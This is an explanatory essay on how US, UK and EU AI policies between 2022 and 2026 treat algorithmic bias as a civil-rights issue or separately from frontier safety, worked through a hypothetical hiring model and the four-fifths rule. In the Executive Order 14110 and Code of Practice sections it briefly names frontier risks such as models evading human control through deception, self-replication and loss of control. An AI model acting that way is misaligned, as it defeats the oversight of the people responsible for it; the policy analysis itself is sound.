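# How governments' AI policies place bias: as a civil-rights matter or beside frontier safety, 2022 to 2026

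## 2022: The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats bias as a civil-rights problem

Employers use AI systems to screen job applicants, lenders use them to price loans, and hospitals use them to pick out patients who need extra care. Some of these systems disfavour one group of people without good reason. A government that wants to act on this has to decide whether to treat it as a violation of people's rights, like a landlord's refusal to rent to Black tenants, or as a safety failure in a product that does not work. Often it is both. The White House's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections* describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' future needs from the cost of their past care. Black patients generally have less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on white patients who were about as ill. The algorithm therefore scored them as less needy, which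 was both discriminatory and medically wrong.

The choice of label matters because different machinery comes with each. Under what one can call the civil-rights framing, AI bias is a breach of people's rights, and the use of a system triggers the legal duty. A program that sorts job applications falls under the rules because it sorts job applications, whether it is the most advanced model in the world or a short script. Civil-rights agencies, sector regulators and courts do the enforcing, often after a complaint from someone who lost out. The harm that counts is the lost job, loan or treatment. (The European Union's version goes by the name of the fundamental-rights approach.)

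The frontier-safety framing starts from severe harms that frontier models might cause, such as a large cyberattack, help with building a biological weapon, or a system that escapes human control. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Legal duties depend on what the model can do or on its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which laws use as a rough proxy for capability. A small hiring model would fall far below the threshold for these duties, however many people it wrongly rejected. Enforcement tends to fall to a specialised AI office that deals with the few companies able to build frontier models.

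A government can adopt both framings. The United States began with civil rights, partly because it could build on half a century of law on biased selection methods.

### A hiring model and the four-fifths rule

A hypothetical company uses a model to read job applications and decide who gets an interview. One hundred people apply from group A and one hundred from group B (for example, men and women). The model selects 60 from group A and 36 from group B.

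If the company had told its supplier to mark down group B, this would be disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait. But suppose the company had no such intent. It trained the model on its past employees, most of them from group A, and the model learned to score applicants higher for traits those employees shared. The White House describes a real hiring tool that learned from a mostly male workforce and then penalised résumés containing the word "women's". Unintentional discrimination of this kind is called disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule harms one protected group more than others without adequate justification.

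Chiraag Bains, a civil-rights lawyer who served in the Biden White House, argues that disparate impact is the most important doctrine for AI because few developers set out to discriminate, and when a model does treat people differently by race or sex, trade secrecy and complexity make this very hard for outsiders to discover. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), in which Black workers at a North Carolina power plant challenged the company's requirement of a high-school diploma and passing marks on two aptitude tests. Neither requirement had been shown to relate to the work, and both excluded Black applicants at much higher rates than white applicants. A unanimous Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination, covers practices that are neutral in form but discriminatory in effect. Congress added the doctrine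 to the statute in 1991.

According to Bains, a case has three steps. First, the applicants must show a statistically significant disparity, measured against the people who were qualified and available for the job, not the general population. The employer must then prove that its method is job-related and serves a business necessity. If it does, the applicants still win if they identify another method that would serve the employer's legitimate interest with a less discriminatory effect.

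For the statistical part, US agencies have a rule of thumb. In guidelines that date from 1978 and that the EEOC (2024), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, still carried in its regulations, they compare each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group. A rate below four-fifths of the highest generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", the agencies' term for the gap before anyone has asked whether it has a justification. For the hiring model the sum is short:

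36% ÷ 60% = 0.6

This is below 0.8, so the model fails. Group B would have needed 48 passes to reach the line.

A ratio of 0.6 is low enough for the agencies to look into the gap. It doesn't show why the gap exists, whether anyone intended it, or whether the model is any good at finding people who can do the job. The ratio also doesn't account for how many people applied. With a hundred applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a thousand. If ten people had applied from each group and the model had passed six and four, the ratio would be 0.67, which also fails, but two groups with identical prospects would differ by that much about half the time. Under the EEOC's guidelines, a failing ratio may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A passing ratio can also hide a gap that matters.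 A model that passed 60% of one group and 50% of another would pass with a ratio of 0.83, but over tens of thousands of applicants the gap could still count as adverse impact if it mattered in practice. A recruitment drive that brought in an unusual set of applicants from group B could also lower the ratio, even if nothing was wrong with the model.

The model's place in the hiring process also matters. If the company's interviewers offset the disparity from screening, so that final hires showed no adverse impact, the agencies would not usually pursue the screening step by itself.

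If they do pursue it, the company's defence is a validity study, which is evidence that the model measures something the job needs. The most direct evidence would be that people with high scores went on to perform better at work. The company could also show that the model tests a representative sample of the job's tasks, or that it measures a trait important to doing them well. It would also have to look for alternatives, because the guidelines direct employers to choose the method with less adverse impact when two are about equally valid. Many AI tools rank people as well as screen them, and evidence that justifies a pass mark may not be enough to justify ranking everyone above it.

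These guidelines may not last much longer. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that they are unlawful, and the federal personnel office, OPM, then removed them from its own hiring rules. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC projected November 2026 for a final step to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. These actions are part of a wider federal campaign against disparate impact. The 1991 statute is still in force.

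### What the Blueprint contains

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022. It had announced a year earlier that it would develop a bill of rights for "an AI-powered world", and had since held panel discussions and public listening sessions and issued a formal request for information. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, three of the office's officials, wrote in the Blueprint's announcement that they had heard from hundreds of people, including workers, high-school students, software engineers, chief executives and community activists. The harms they cited were all injuries to particular people from systems already in use: older people who lost health benefits when an algorithm changed, a student whom AI video surveillance wrongly accused of cheating, fathers whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition,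 and Black patients who missed a kidney transplant because an AI rated them as lower risk.

The Blueprint sets out five principles. People should have safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation when an automated system affects them, and a human alternative to that system.

Under the office's definition, algorithmic discrimination occurs when automated systems contribute to "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring ..." based on a protected trait such as race, sex, religion, age or disability. This covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and the word "unjustified" leaves room for a defence like the one employers have under Title VII. Because the system need only "contribute", the definition also covers decisions it does not make alone. The office added that such discrimination "may" violate the law,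 depending on the circumstances, so the definition is somewhat broader than the statutes.

The Blueprint's scope test clearly reflects the civil-rights framing. The principles apply to any automated system with the potential to meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The office decided against defining the scope by technology, explaining that technical capabilities change quickly and that less sophisticated tools do the same harms.

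The Blueprint lists safety first, but the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy used the word roughly as a medical-device regulator would. It said developers should consult the people affected, test a system before deployment, monitor it afterwards, and be willing to withdraw it if it does not work. They should also guard against foreseeable misuse as well as faults in the intended use. One of the Blueprint's examples, which Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* highlighted on the day of release, was a model for predicting sepsis in hospital patients that underperformed and wore staff down with false alarms. Later governments that used "AI safety" to mean protection against weapons and loss of control were using the word in a rather different sense.

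The Blueprint's technical companion recommends, in its chapter on discrimination, that developers and buyers assess equity when they design or buy a system. They should examine the data, its history and who might be disadvantaged. The assessment should cover people in rural areas and people in persistent poverty as well as the groups that discrimination law protects. The data should represent the communities where the system will operate. Developers should also search for proxies, which are attributes that correlate closely enough with a protected trait to stand in for it, and remove them or at least limit their weight.

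The White House chapter also calls for disparity testing, both before deployment and during use. It has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Whenever a deployed system disfavours a group, whoever runs it should document the disparity and the justification for keeping the system. Testers should use several measures, including parity (whether groups pass at similar rates) and calibration (whether the same score means the same thing for each group). These measures can conflict. If a larger share of one group's applicants would do the job well, a calibrated model will generally pass that group at a higher rate, and the chapter does not specify which measure should take priority. It tells developers to compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact, and to reconsider using the system at all if they cannot adequately reduce the disparity.

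The chapter calls for independent evaluation and an algorithmic impact assessment so that outsiders can check an organisation's work on bias. The assessment should report in plain language the test results, any remaining disparities and the attempts to fix them, and the organisation should publish it whenever possible.

### Legal weight and reception

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president and has no inspectors, published the Blueprint as a "non-binding" white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy". The Blueprint created no rights that anyone could enforce in court. The office also allowed wide latitude for law enforcement and national security, where it accepted that some of the principles might not apply.

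The administration answered that other bodies did have powers. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability*, a fact sheet published the same day, listed what they were doing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when a black-box model made the decision. The health department had proposed a rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms, the housing department was preparing guidance on tenant screening, and the Federal Trade Commission was exploring rules on algorithmic discrimination. This is a serious reply, though much of what it listed was still only proposed or planned.

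The newsletter *The Technology 202* (2022) criticized the principles as opt-in and pointed out that companies could ignore them unless agencies or Congress followed through. Axios thought the White House was late, since IBM had published AI principles in 2017, the EU in 2019 and the Vatican in 2020. The HR Policy Association, which represents employers, told its members that the administration was treading "(very) lightly" and that issuing only a blueprint was a step back from the original plan.

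Axios described a split in the industry between companies that said they wanted to develop AI responsibly and others that wanted to advance it as fast as possible, whatever the problems. It judged that the second group all but ruled out voluntary guard rails. The worry about slowing AI down was already familiar in Washington. In 2020 the first Trump administration had given agencies ten principles for AI rules and warned against over-regulation.

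Nelson and colleagues reported that nearly everyone who spoke up in the consultation wanted clear federal leadership and guidelines, and the Blueprint supplied the guidelines. A year later, The Conversation's *Biden's executive order puts civil rights in the middle* credited the Blueprint with starting a debate about how AI could advance under fair principles. President Biden cited the Blueprint in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which, unlike the Blueprint, gave agencies instructions.

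If the company with the invented hiring model followed the Blueprint, it would examine its past hiring data before training on it and look for features that stand in for membership of group B. It would find the gap between 60 and 36 in testing, before using the model on real applicants. Suppose its engineers then built a second version that predicted job performance equally well and passed 58 from group A and 50 from group B, a ratio of 0.86. The company should use the second version, publish the results if it can, tell applicants that a model is screening them and how it contributed to the outcome, and let rejected applicants appeal to a person.

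The company could also do none of this and keep the first version. No agency could fine the company for ignoring the Blueprint, and no applicant could sue under it. An applicant from group B would have to rely on Title VII, which already covered the company before the Blueprint appeared. Seven months later, the EEOC also relied on Title VII in *Title VII and AI* (2023), a guide to how the existing rules on adverse impact may apply to AI selection tools.

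## 2023: A US order joins bias and frontier safety, and the Bletchley summit separates them

By the autumn of 2023, governments were worrying about what larger AI models might soon be able to do. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that dealt with both frontier models and civil rights. On 1 and 2 November, delegates from 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in Britain for a summit that was mostly about frontier models.

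### Executive Order 14110

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covers frontier models in Section 4 and civil rights in Section 7. In *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) count eight subsections in Section 4, the longest part of the order. Their topics range from biological weapons to labels for AI-generated content.

The order's strictest rules concern the "dual-use foundation model". This is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The order gives three examples of such tasks, none of which is discrimination: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and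 evading human control through deception.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. They had to disclose their training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, how they protected the training process and the parameters from theft or tampering, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and harmful behaviour. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that capacity would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

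The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a statute from 1950 that lets the president place demands on private industry for national defence.

Section 7 instead instructs federal officials, not companies, and covers criminal justice, public benefits, hiring and housing. The Attorney General had to support agencies in enforcing existing discrimination law, convene the heads of the federal civil-rights offices within 90 days, and report within a year on AI in sentencing, bail, policing and prisons. The health department had to publish a plan for the algorithms that states use to run benefits, and the plan had to promote checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human reviewer. The housing department had to issue guidance on tenant screening and on the algorithms that deliver housing advertisements. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding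 discrimination when they hire with AI.

The order used even weaker language for agencies independent of the president. It "encouraged" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider requiring the firms they regulate to check their underwriting models for bias.

So the frontier half compelled companies and the civil-rights half mostly produced guidance. This does not show that Washington took only the frontier half seriously, because a president cannot create duties for private companies without a statute. Statutes against discrimination already existed, and Title VII forbids an employer to use an unjustifiably biased model, with or without guidance. Frontier models had no comparable law, so the White House used one meant for defence production and obtained only information. The reporting duty did not stop a developer from releasing a model with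 alarming test results, as long as it reported them.

The order's two halves overlap in its definition of red-teaming, which includes the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so a developer's tests could have covered bias. But a developer could have left bias out of its first reports, because until the National Institute of Standards and Technology had written its guidance on testing, developers had to report only results concerning biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

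The invented hiring model, which passes 60 applicants from group A and 36 from group B, would fall far below the compute threshold. If its maker had built it on top of a frontier model, the developer of that larger model would have had to file reports about weapons and hacking, but not about who gets an interview. Only Section 7 could have affected the hiring company, and only if the company was a federal contractor, in which case it would have received guidance. Any other employer would have remained under Title VII, as before.

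### One memo for rights and safety

The administration came closest to a single mechanism in its rules for the government's own use of AI. Section 10 of the order told the White House budget office to set minimum practices for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, and to base them partly on the Blueprint. The office's director, Shalanda Young, set those practices in March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memo known to officials as M-24-10. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using any system that fell short. The memo made practices that the Blueprint had only recommended compulsory, but only for the government's own AI.

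Young defined two categories of AI. AI is "rights-impacting" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It is "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. She also listed uses that agencies had to presume fell into each category. The rights list includes credit scoring, tenant screening and pre-employment screening, and the safety list includes the control of dams, power grids and vehicles. Both lists include medical diagnosis and the allocation of care in public insurance, which suits cases like the healthcare algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs.

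For AI in either category, an agency had to weigh the expected benefits against the risks, test the system in conditions close to real use, and have someone who had not helped develop it review the results. After that, it had to monitor the system, train the staff who used it and keep the public informed. For rights-impacting AI, it also had to look for proxies for protected traits, compare the system's performance across demographic groups, consult affected communities and tell people when AI had led to a decision against them. Where practicable, people could opt out of the AI in advance or ask a human to reconsider a decision.

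This is the clearest case of a government handling bias and safety together, but the safety is mostly ordinary engineering safety, such as that of a dam. Young set no threshold for training compute and told agencies not to exclude any AI system for being too simple. Duties in both categories depend on what a system does, so one procedure could serve for both. She made only recommendations about frontier models. She encouraged agencies that bought generative AI to ask for red-team results, and she listed discriminatory outputs first among the things to test for.

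A federal agency that wanted to use the hiring model would have faced many more requirements than a private employer did. Young's memo called for comparisons of accuracy and similar measures, not of pass rates, so the ratio of 0.6 would not have failed the model automatically. But the agency would have had to check whether the model was less accurate for group B, reduce any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination, and abandon the model if it couldn't. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or get in the way of critical operations, and the intelligence agencies were exempt from these practices. After the next president revoked the order, the Office of Management and Budget rescinded and replaced the memo.

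### "Existential for him?"

Vice-President Kamala Harris presented the American position in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) granted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. She then described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were not existential for the man, the woman and the father's family, and concluded that AI safety has to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

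This argument about priorities is weaker than it sounds, because the word "existential" changes its meaning halfway through, and a listener who ranks risks by the number of lives at stake has no reason to change the ranking. Harris's stronger points were that the harms to individuals were already happening and that existing laws already applied to AI companies. She wanted to address both concerns. In the same speech she announced a US AI Safety Institute to create standards for testing models, and $200 million from ten philanthropies for aims that included preventing discrimination.

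### Did Bletchley sideline bias?

Many people outside the summit thought its British hosts had defined safety too narrowly. On the day Biden signed his order, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International and the British and American trade-union federations. They called the summit a closed-door event preoccupied with "remote 'existential risks'" from systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules. Cantwell-Corn, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes their examples of what the summit neglected, such as workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers profiled unfairly by lenders for their identity or postcode.

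Seven organisations and five individuals who attended the summit signed a second letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They included the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Alondra Nelson, one of the officials behind the Blueprint. Press accounts gave the number as eleven organisations, and Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* also made the letter sound harsher than it is. The signatories wanted governments to start by enforcing existing laws. They did not dismiss frontier risk, but argued that a society without institutions and legal powers for today's harms would be unprepared for later ones.

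The real disagreement is over that last claim. If it's right, work on bias also prepares governments for frontier risk. It seems partly right to me, because independent testing, liability and powers to punish would be useful against either.

 But a regulator that can judge a hiring tool cannot, on that account, judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a US research group that also signed the letter, addressed the leaders and company executives on the second day. *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023) is mainly about the concentration of power in a few firms. Commenting on the companies' voluntary testing commitments, Kak asked "safety for whom?" and cited Harris's examples. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, went further. She told Scientific American that regulation should start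 from people and their rights because, she said, companies were suspiciously comfortable with talk of risk.

The agenda supports much of the complaint. The programme, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), listed bias under one of the first day's eight roundtables, alongside election disruption, crime and global inequality. Three other roundtables covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. The published outcomes, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), no longer mentioned bias in the description of that roundtable, although its participants had discussed it. They concluded that frontier AI posed an "existential threat" to democracy, civil rights and fairness, among other things, and wanted evaluations that took account of how people use a model in practice. Their chair, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, signed the attendees' letter. Matt Clifford,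 who had helped to organise the summit for Sunak, told a UK parliamentary committee that he and his colleagues "very much" saw bias and discrimination as dimensions of safety.

The critics had a weaker case on attendance, at least for the first day. The guest list, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 46 academic and civil-society bodies and 40 from industry. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, attended, as did the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. But the list has no trade union, and several of the 46, such as the Centre for AI Safety, work mainly on severe risks. Sunak invited only a small group for the second day, and Kak called herself one of "woefully few" civil-society voices in the room.

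*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) notes that AI was already in use in housing, employment and justice. It lists fairness and "bias mitigation" among the matters to address, calls them all "critically important", and leaves the work on them to existing forums and other initiatives. The joint agenda at the end is for frontier risk, and it calls for a shared scientific understanding of that risk and national policies that include safety testing. The summit's practical results also concerned frontier AI. They were a plan for governments to help test new models and a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is fair to say that the summit sidelined bias, though it did not ignore it, because it acknowledged the problem but gave nobody the task of working on it.

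Sunak's government had a reasonable case for a narrow summit. The UK government's account of the consultations beforehand described the event as "predominantly focused" on frontier risks but open to wider discussion. The Declaration supports that focus by noting that nobody fully understood what frontier models could do and that many of the risks cross borders. Biased hiring already fell under national law, and British policy was to leave such harms to existing regulators. The Council of Europe was also negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, which Britain and others welcomed at the summit. It also seems unlikely that 28 countries, including China and Saudi Arabia, could have agreed in two days on what counts as discrimination.

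The case depends on those regulators doing the work. Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* noted that none of them attended the summit, although a forum of four regulators took part in a fringe event. The Open Rights Group, which helped to organise the first letter, complained that British public bodies were using automated decisions that exposed people to bias "on a massive scale". Nothing agreed at Bletchley would have applied to the hiring model. A rejected British applicant from group B would have had to bring a claim under the Equality Act 2010, which bans indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact.

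### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

Britain did set up one body that might have kept the two concerns together, the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the institute as exploring all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to loss of control. Companies at the summit committed to work with it on testing their frontier models before release. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* lists the institute's three core functions. The first is testing advanced systems, and the example given is a technique for analysing training data for bias.

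In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science and technology committee in a letter that the institute would study the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said loss of control remained one of its concerns, citing Bengio's warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

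Kyle maintained that little had changed. In a statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always" had, and that its work didn't "centre on" deciding what counts as bias. This plausibly describes the institute's main interests, given the summit that produced it, but it doesn't fit the founding remit, which expressly included bias. The attendees at Bletchley, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, had also asked that any new institute study AI where people use it, not only in the laboratory.

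Kyle assigned bias to his own department, which was funding technical and social solutions through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and working on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that systems are safe and responsible to use. Neither programme gives a rejected job applicant a remedy. The institute could not have provided one either, but unlike the Fairness Innovation Challenge, it had an arrangement with the leading companies to examine their models before the public could use them.

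## 2024 to 2026: The EU AI Act puts both concerns in one law, on separate tracks

Five weeks after the Bletchley summit, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed on a law that covers both biased hiring tools and frontier models. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, explains that the European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and that Parliament and the national governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The law therefore regulates systems by their use and models by their capability. The two sets of rules have largely different enforcers and, since a 2026 amendment, different timetables.

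### Fundamental rights in a product-safety law

Under Article 1, the Act aims to protect health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including freedom from discrimination. Its compliance and enforcement procedures come from product-safety law, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* points out. A toy manufacturer, for example, checks its product against legal requirements, usually by following technical standards, and declares that it complies. A market surveillance authority can later inspect the toy and take it off sale. This approach is harder to apply to discrimination. An engineer can measure whether a part is small enough to choke a child, but courts decide case by case whether a gap between two groups is justified and therefore lawful.

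The bans in Article 5 cover bias only in extreme cases. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, and recognising emotions at work or school. The hiring model from the first section does none of these things, though a version that inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews could well be illegal.

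Most of the duties on discrimination concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because it is used in one of the eight areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas can be exempt if it performs only a minor task, unless it profiles people. The hiring model evaluates applicants, so it is high-risk regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

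Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to examine the training and testing data for biases likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The provider must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The article has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule. What counts as prohibited discrimination depends on the EU's equality directives, which also ban indirect discrimination, the European equivalent of disparate impact.

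A provider can hardly test for bias without knowing who belongs to which group, but EU data-protection law generally forbids processing data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation. The Act makes an exception for bias checks, under strict conditions. The provider may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Sex is not specially protected data, so the hiring company would need the exception if groups A and B were ethnic groups, but not if they were men and women.

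Article 27 adds a fundamental-rights impact assessment, in which the organisation using a high-risk system (the "deployer") describes how it will use the system, whom the system could harm and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. Public bodies must do one, as must private firms that provide public services or use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the European arm of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that this excludes the vast majority of organisations. For example, a supermarket chain could screen applicants with the hiring model without doing the assessment required of a public hospital using the same model.

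The invented company trained its model itself, so it is both provider and deployer. It would have to examine its data, document the system, keep logs, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it was using a model. It would then declare that the system complied. For hiring tools, no outside body checks this declaration in advance. Proper testing would show that the model passes 60 applicants from group A and 36 from group B, and the company would have to reduce the gap or be ready to justify it to a national authority. A large company that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties are roughly the Blueprint's precautions with penalties attached, but the company does not have to meet any of them before December 2027.

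### The frontier track

Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US threshold in Executive Order 14110. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk, for instance because many businesses use it.

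Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it (including with adversarial tests), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack and theft. These duties go well beyond the American order, which required only reports. The experts who drafted the detailed safety rules assumed they would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

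The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Discrimination harms fundamental rights, but it may not be specific to the most capable models, since much simpler software discriminates too. The definition therefore left it open to dispute whether frontier developers had to test for discrimination.

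### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The dispute was over the Code of Practice, a voluntary manual for developers on how to meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission's AI Office, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. Under the first draft, of November 2024, signatories were to base their work on a list of systemic risks. A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* reports that large-scale discrimination was on that list, after cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and manipulation.

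CDT Europe (2024) objected that the drafters had ranked speculative dangers above a harm for which researchers already had plenty of evidence. It also wanted them to drop the words "large-scale", because they might lead developers to neglect small minorities, and "illegal", because it was unclear how equality law applied to these models. The second draft, a month later, kept "large-scale illegal discrimination" among the risks that signatories had to treat as systemic, according to Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*.

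In the third draft, of March 2025, the experts moved discrimination to a list of optional risks. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) protested in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that only four risks remained compulsory. Two of the writers had taken part in the drafting process, and the third had helped to write the Act as a European Parliament staffer. By their account, the optional list also included privacy, child sexual abuse material, major accidents, critical infrastructure and the environment, so the experts had not singled out bias.

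The drafters mainly argued that, under the Act, a risk is systemic only if it arises from capabilities at the frontier. They also wrote that other laws would deal better with the optional risks, naming the Act's own rules on AI systems, the data-protection regulation and the EU's two laws on digital platforms. According to CDT's letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), another aim was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter's signatories, who included the Ada Lovelace Institute, answered that nearly all of those frameworks neglected human rights.

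The Act's lead negotiators supported the critics on the legal point, writing to the Commission that a model's reach alone could make a risk systemic. The Act's wording favours the drafters more than that letter suggests, because a risk that has a significant impact through reach or harm to fundamental rights must still be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. However, recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks, so it would be hard to argue that they can never qualify. CDT also answered the drafters on their own terms, citing research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones did and were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds generally, some discrimination grows with capability.

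The critics had a stronger case about the other laws. As CDT pointed out, the Act's rules on bias apply to a product built on a frontier model only if the product is itself high-risk. One of the platform laws requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the other does not require companies to assess risks to rights. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model is responsible for bias that it may not be able to find or remove. The third draft made finding and removing that bias harder by letting the model's developer withhold from such companies what it had done to detect bias in its training data.

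The European Commission's final *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, is a compromise closer to the drafters' position. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory must also list other possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination, and then decide which of them are systemic. One of the tests is whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer can therefore consider discrimination, conclude that it fails this test and assess it no further.

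Only one rule in the Code might require the developer of a frontier model to deal with the case of a rejected job applicant. If its model leads, even indirectly, to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, the developer must report this to the AI Office within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, compared with five days for a cybersecurity breach. The rule applies only after the harm has happened and someone has noticed it.

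### The 2026 amendment

Parliament and the national governments changed the timetable in July 2026, less than a month before the duties for hiring systems were due to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to delays in both the technical standards and the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendment did not defer the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models.

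| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas, including hiring |
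| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

Under the original Act, the Commission's enforcement powers and the Annex III duties would have started on the same day. The Annex III duties now start sixteen months after the enforcement powers. During that time, the Commission can fine a frontier developer for neglecting cyber risks, but no authority can use the Act to fine an employer for failing to check a hiring model for bias.

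Biased hiring remains illegal in the meantime, because the bans and ordinary equality law both apply. Under equality law, an applicant who can show facts that suggest discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Those facts are hard to get, since a rejected applicant from group B knows her own result but not the two groups' pass rates. Article 77 of the Act was meant to help by letting national equality bodies obtain the documents that companies must keep under the Act, but the hiring company has no duty to write most of them until December 2027.

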